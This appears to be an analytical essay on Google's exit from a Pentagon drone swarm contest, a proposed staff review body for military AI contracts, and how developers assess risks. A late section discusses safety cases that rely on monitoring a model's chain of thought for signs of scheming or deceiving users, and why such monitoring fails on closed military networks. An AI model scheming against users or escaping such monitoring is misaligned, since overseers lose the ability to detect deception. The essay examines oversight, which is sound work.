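In early 2026, Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for controlling drone swarms by voice. The software would turn a commander's spoken orders, such as "left", into digital instructions. Later stages of the six-month contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", so the work would probably have moved closer to attacking targets.

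Google's entry in a Pentagon drone swarm contest advanced, but on 11 February the company told the government that it was dropping out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed this in late April. According to company records that Bloomberg reviewed, Google withdrew after an internal ethics review but officially cited a lack of "resourcing". A Google spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the ethics review, according to the fuller text in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*.

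The ethics review may have been the real reason. If so, Google had a motive to give the Pentagon a blander explanation, because it hoped to sell the department much more. But the review may also have been routine. Google says it evaluates hundreds of government opportunities a year, and it presumably turns down many for ordinary commercial reasons.

Nobody has shown that protest caused Google's withdrawal from the contest. The petition to Jeff Dean and the joint letter from Google and OpenAI staff came about two weeks after it. Alex Turner had emailed Sundar Pichai and two other executives earlier, on 9 February, but his email was about immigration enforcement. It is unclear how many employees knew that Google had entered the contest. The only staff reactions in the records are from people who had worked on the entry, and several of them were disappointed that Google withdrew.

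Protest may have had an indirect influence. The executives remembered Maven, and a drone swarm is much closer than Maven's video labelling to the autonomous weapons that AI researchers most dislike. They could have expected staff to object before anyone complained. This is plausible, but it would mean the executives were judging staff anger as much as the danger of the technology.

Other developers judged the contest differently. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic applied while it was arguing with the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use. Anthropic had decided that its entry did not cross its red lines and would help develop and test the technology. The Pentagon picked OpenAI, Palantir and xAI but not Anthropic. Anthropic was therefore willing to do work that Google gave up, even though its public limits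 on autonomous weapons were stricter than Google's.

### The review body Turner proposed

Turner wanted Google to have a review process that management could not quietly ignore. He has published a generic version of the proposal he sent to Demis Hassabis, as Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026). It sets two standards for AI sold to armed forces, intelligence agencies and police:

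- **Human control over force.** Nobody may use the company's AI in a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person exercises appropriate control over each attack. That person must be accountable and form an independent judgment. A system that produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly fails the standard, even if an officer approves each one.
- **No untargeted profiling.** Nobody may use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people who are not already under investigation for reasons specific to them. The standard covers data bought from brokers, which was the gap in OpenAI's first contract. It also gives extra protection to Americans and anyone in the United States.

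The standards leave most military work alone, including logistics, translation and automatic defences against incoming missiles.

The chief scientist would appoint seven senior staff to a review body that would compare contracts with these standards. At least four would come from AI research, two from teams that work with government customers, and one from another field, such as the law of war. The body could find that a contract broke a standard, but it could not block the contract. Only the chief scientist or the chief executive could overrule a finding, and they would have to explain why in writing.

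The review body could delay a risky contract for longer than the ten-day cap Turner describes. It would have ten business days to review the contract and could extend this by up to ten more. The review period would start only once the body had the complete documents, and the body itself would decide what counted as complete.

The main sanction is disclosure inside the company. Every year, employees who work on the AI concerned would learn how many times leaders had overruled the body, and at what level. The findings and the leaders' reasons would stay confidential under legal privilege.

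### An invented contract under Turner's rules

Suppose an army wants to run a general-purpose model on a network cut off from the internet to rank targets for airstrikes. One officer would check 600 recommendations in a ten-hour shift, or one a minute. A member of the review body is on the team that negotiated the deal and has to stand aside, leaving six to vote.

The minute allowed under the contract is probably too short to judge the risk to civilians, although Turner's rules set no fixed minimum. The contract also conflicts with those rules because they forbid any targeting work on a network where the company cannot monitor its model or suspend the service.

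| Business day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The body confirms that it has the complete documents |
| 10 | It extends the review |
| 20 | It finds, by five votes to one, that the contract breaks the standard on human control |
| 22 | The chief scientist receives the finding |
| 24 | The chief scientist passes it to the chief executive, who overrules it in writing and signs the same day |
| Later | The same five members maintain their finding, which is enough to send it to a committee of the company's board |

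The company signs after about five weeks. The board committee does not have to act, and the count of overruled findings in the next yearly report goes up by one.

Employees could also ask whether a deployment they worked on complied with the standards, and the body would have to answer within ten business days. If leaders had overruled a finding, the company could not force an engineer assigned to the project to stay on it. This resembles the right to refuse that DeepMind's union organisers want, but it depends on an expert finding rather than the individual's conscience.

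The army could instead accept a network connected to the company and give its officer 60 recommendations a shift, which would allow ten minutes for each. The body might then approve the contract. The strongest argument for the proposal is that a review that begins before signing can improve a deal that a petition could only oppose.

A weakness of Turner's framework is its heavy reliance on the chief scientist, who picks the body's members and can remove them with a written explanation. Turner had Dean in mind, and Dean left Google four months after Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis. The body's chair would have taken over the chief scientist's powers, but a new chair without Dean's standing would have found it harder to confront Pichai. Management could also abolish the body on 30 days' notice, though it would have to tell staff about any unresolved findings.

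Google also had reasons to reject the framework. The ban on targeting over closed networks goes well beyond advice, and the framework rejects "any lawful use", the term the Pentagon was demanding from every supplier, as a sufficient standard. Turner argued that documented reviews would help a company defend itself if someone sued over civilian deaths. He cited a $42 million verdict, upheld in 2026, against a contractor over abuses at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. But a company's lawyers might worry that a court would reject its claim that the reviews were privileged and let plaintiffs see warnings that the chief executive had overruled.

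The DeepMind employees who wrote to their leaders in 2024 had also asked for a new governance body. Google is not known to have adopted either proposal.

### Hassabis and Kirsch on trust

Hassabis once wanted formal guarantees too. He told his biographer, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that while negotiating with Google he hoped to protect safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's good faith. He later decided that this was unrealistic, because a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch" and principles written years in advance would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He chose to earn the trust of Google's leaders so that he could help decide each safety question as it came up.

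DeepMind's ethics board and Google's weapons ban were both short-lived, which gives this argument some support. An executive whom colleagues trust can also raise a concern before a deal is far along and adapt to unforeseen technology.

Andreas Kirsch argued the opposite in "Trust is not Governance", an essay he wrote while still a research scientist at DeepMind. He pointed out that Google had effectively abandoned the ethics board, dropped the ban on weapons and surveillance, and then signed the Pentagon contract. He saw that contract as the test of Hassabis's bet on trust.

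Turner independently reached the same conclusion. He argued that an executive who takes part in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, but leaves no public record and has worse incentives, such as company shares and friendships with colleagues. He also noted that Hassabis came to favor relying on trust only after Pichai refused to give DeepMind a more independent structure.

Kirsch's examples are awkward for both sides, because the ethics board and the weapons ban were forms of governance and they also failed. They failed because Google could drop them whenever it liked. Turner's framework would only partly fix that weakness, though it would leave evidence of whether experts had objected and what leaders did about it. Hassabis may have changed many decisions in private, but outsiders cannot check.

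He does accept outside checks on what models can do. In 2026 he proposed a US standards body to evaluate the most advanced models. Developers would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Under his proposal, the body would assess the models but not the military contracts under which companies sell them.

### What developers test for

If protest had changed how developers assess capabilities, the change would probably appear in their frontier safety frameworks. The table lists the main dangers that four of these frameworks cover.

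| Developer | Framework | Main dangers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that evade human control |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; automated research; sabotage by AI |
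| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |

None of these frameworks has a category for conventional weapons, choosing targets or military use in general. Some categories, especially cyberattacks, matter to armed forces, but the developers' main worry in those categories is misuse by criminals, terrorists or hostile states. No developer has publicly attributed a change in its framework to employee protest.

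There is a reasonable case for leaving conventional weapons out of the frameworks. The frameworks deal with catastrophes that people could cause only with a model's help, whereas an army already has missiles and is subject to the laws of war. Developers address conventional weapons through usage policies and contracts. The Pentagon also has its own testing rules. OpenAI's contract cites a directive requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic conditions before deployment.

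The Pentagon can test a complete weapon system, but the developer usually knows more about how its model fails. The developer could measure how often the model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, or how often officers notice when a recommendation is wrong. Protesters have rarely asked for tests like these because they have mostly demanded that companies refuse the work, which would make the tests unnecessary.

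OpenAI has given one public example of a risk judgment that affected a military deal. It wrote that it had not pursued classified work earlier because "we did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". By February 2026 it thought they were ready. OpenAI attributes the change to its work on safeguards and does not mention objections from staff.

### A model that its developer cannot monitor

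One staff objection directly concerns capability assessment. Developers increasingly support their safety claims with a "safety case". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) describes this as a convincing argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of harm is acceptably low. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner argues that any credible safety case from DeepMind would rely heavily on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while working on a task. Trained people can check this reasoning for signs that a model is deceiving its users.

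Google cannot do this monitoring on a closed military network, and Turner did not want its engineers to read military secrets. But he worried that by default nobody on the military side would have the training to do it instead. A safety case based on monitoring would then not hold for the classified deployment, even if the model were identical to the public one. He hoped the armed forces would develop the expertise themselves, with help from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

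This objection would be just as strong against supplying a hospital with a closed network, so an executive who is proud to supply the Pentagon could accept it in full. That makes it more likely than an appeal to conscience to influence a risk judgment.

One good reply is that the problem may come from how Google supplies its model rather than from classified work itself, since OpenAI says its own safeguards and cleared staff cover classified use too. Another is that a safety case can rest on evidence that a model is incapable of scheming against its users, and DeepMind has made such a case. If that evidence is sound, monitoring matters less. But this second reply will weaken as models become more capable, and the Pentagon wants each new model within 30 days of its public release.

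Google has not said publicly whether it assessed the classified deployment separately. Turner raised the objection in an essay he published after resigning, and there is no sign that it has changed Google's safety claims.

### Secrecy, customers and departures

Secrecy makes it hard for staff to establish that their concerns are justified. An assessor needs to know what the military does with a model, how often the model is wrong and whether anyone catches the mistakes. Staff without clearances have to argue from the contract's wording and general knowledge, which managers can easily dismiss as speculation. Turner's framework is meant to solve this by having cleared members of the review body write unclassified summaries for the rest, though the government might object even to those.

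Many protesters also raise objections that no test of a model could settle. Sofia Liguori, who had worked at DeepMind on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, told Biddle that she did not want to help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". A more accurate model would not answer that concern, and might make it worse. In her resignation letter she also wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would "definitely be a net evil". An ethics review ought to consider these serious objections, but they would give a team that tests models nothing new to measure, even if it agreed with all of them.

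Resignations may leave the company with fewer people to raise the next objection. Turner worked on AI safety, and René Mayrhofer, the director whose exit Collins reported, worked on security. Both fields train people to look for ways a system could fail. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that two researchers' departures in October drew more attention to how Google oversees its military work, but that attention came from outside the company, which had lost two internal critics.

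Losing even one sceptic can matter in a small group. In the invented contract, a finding would reach the board only if five of the seven members stood by it. If one of the five resigned in protest and the chief scientist chose a replacement who supported the deal, only four would still back the finding and the board would never receive it. Turner anticipated part of this problem. A member who resigned over the handling of a finding would have to tell staff the general nature of the disagreement.

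Leaving also has an advantage, which is that Turner could describe his campaign in public only because he had left. Outsiders would otherwise know very little about how Google handled his proposal. But he could leave only once, whereas an expert who stays can question every new model and contract. This is the best argument for Hassabis's decision to stay, though it depends on managers listening.
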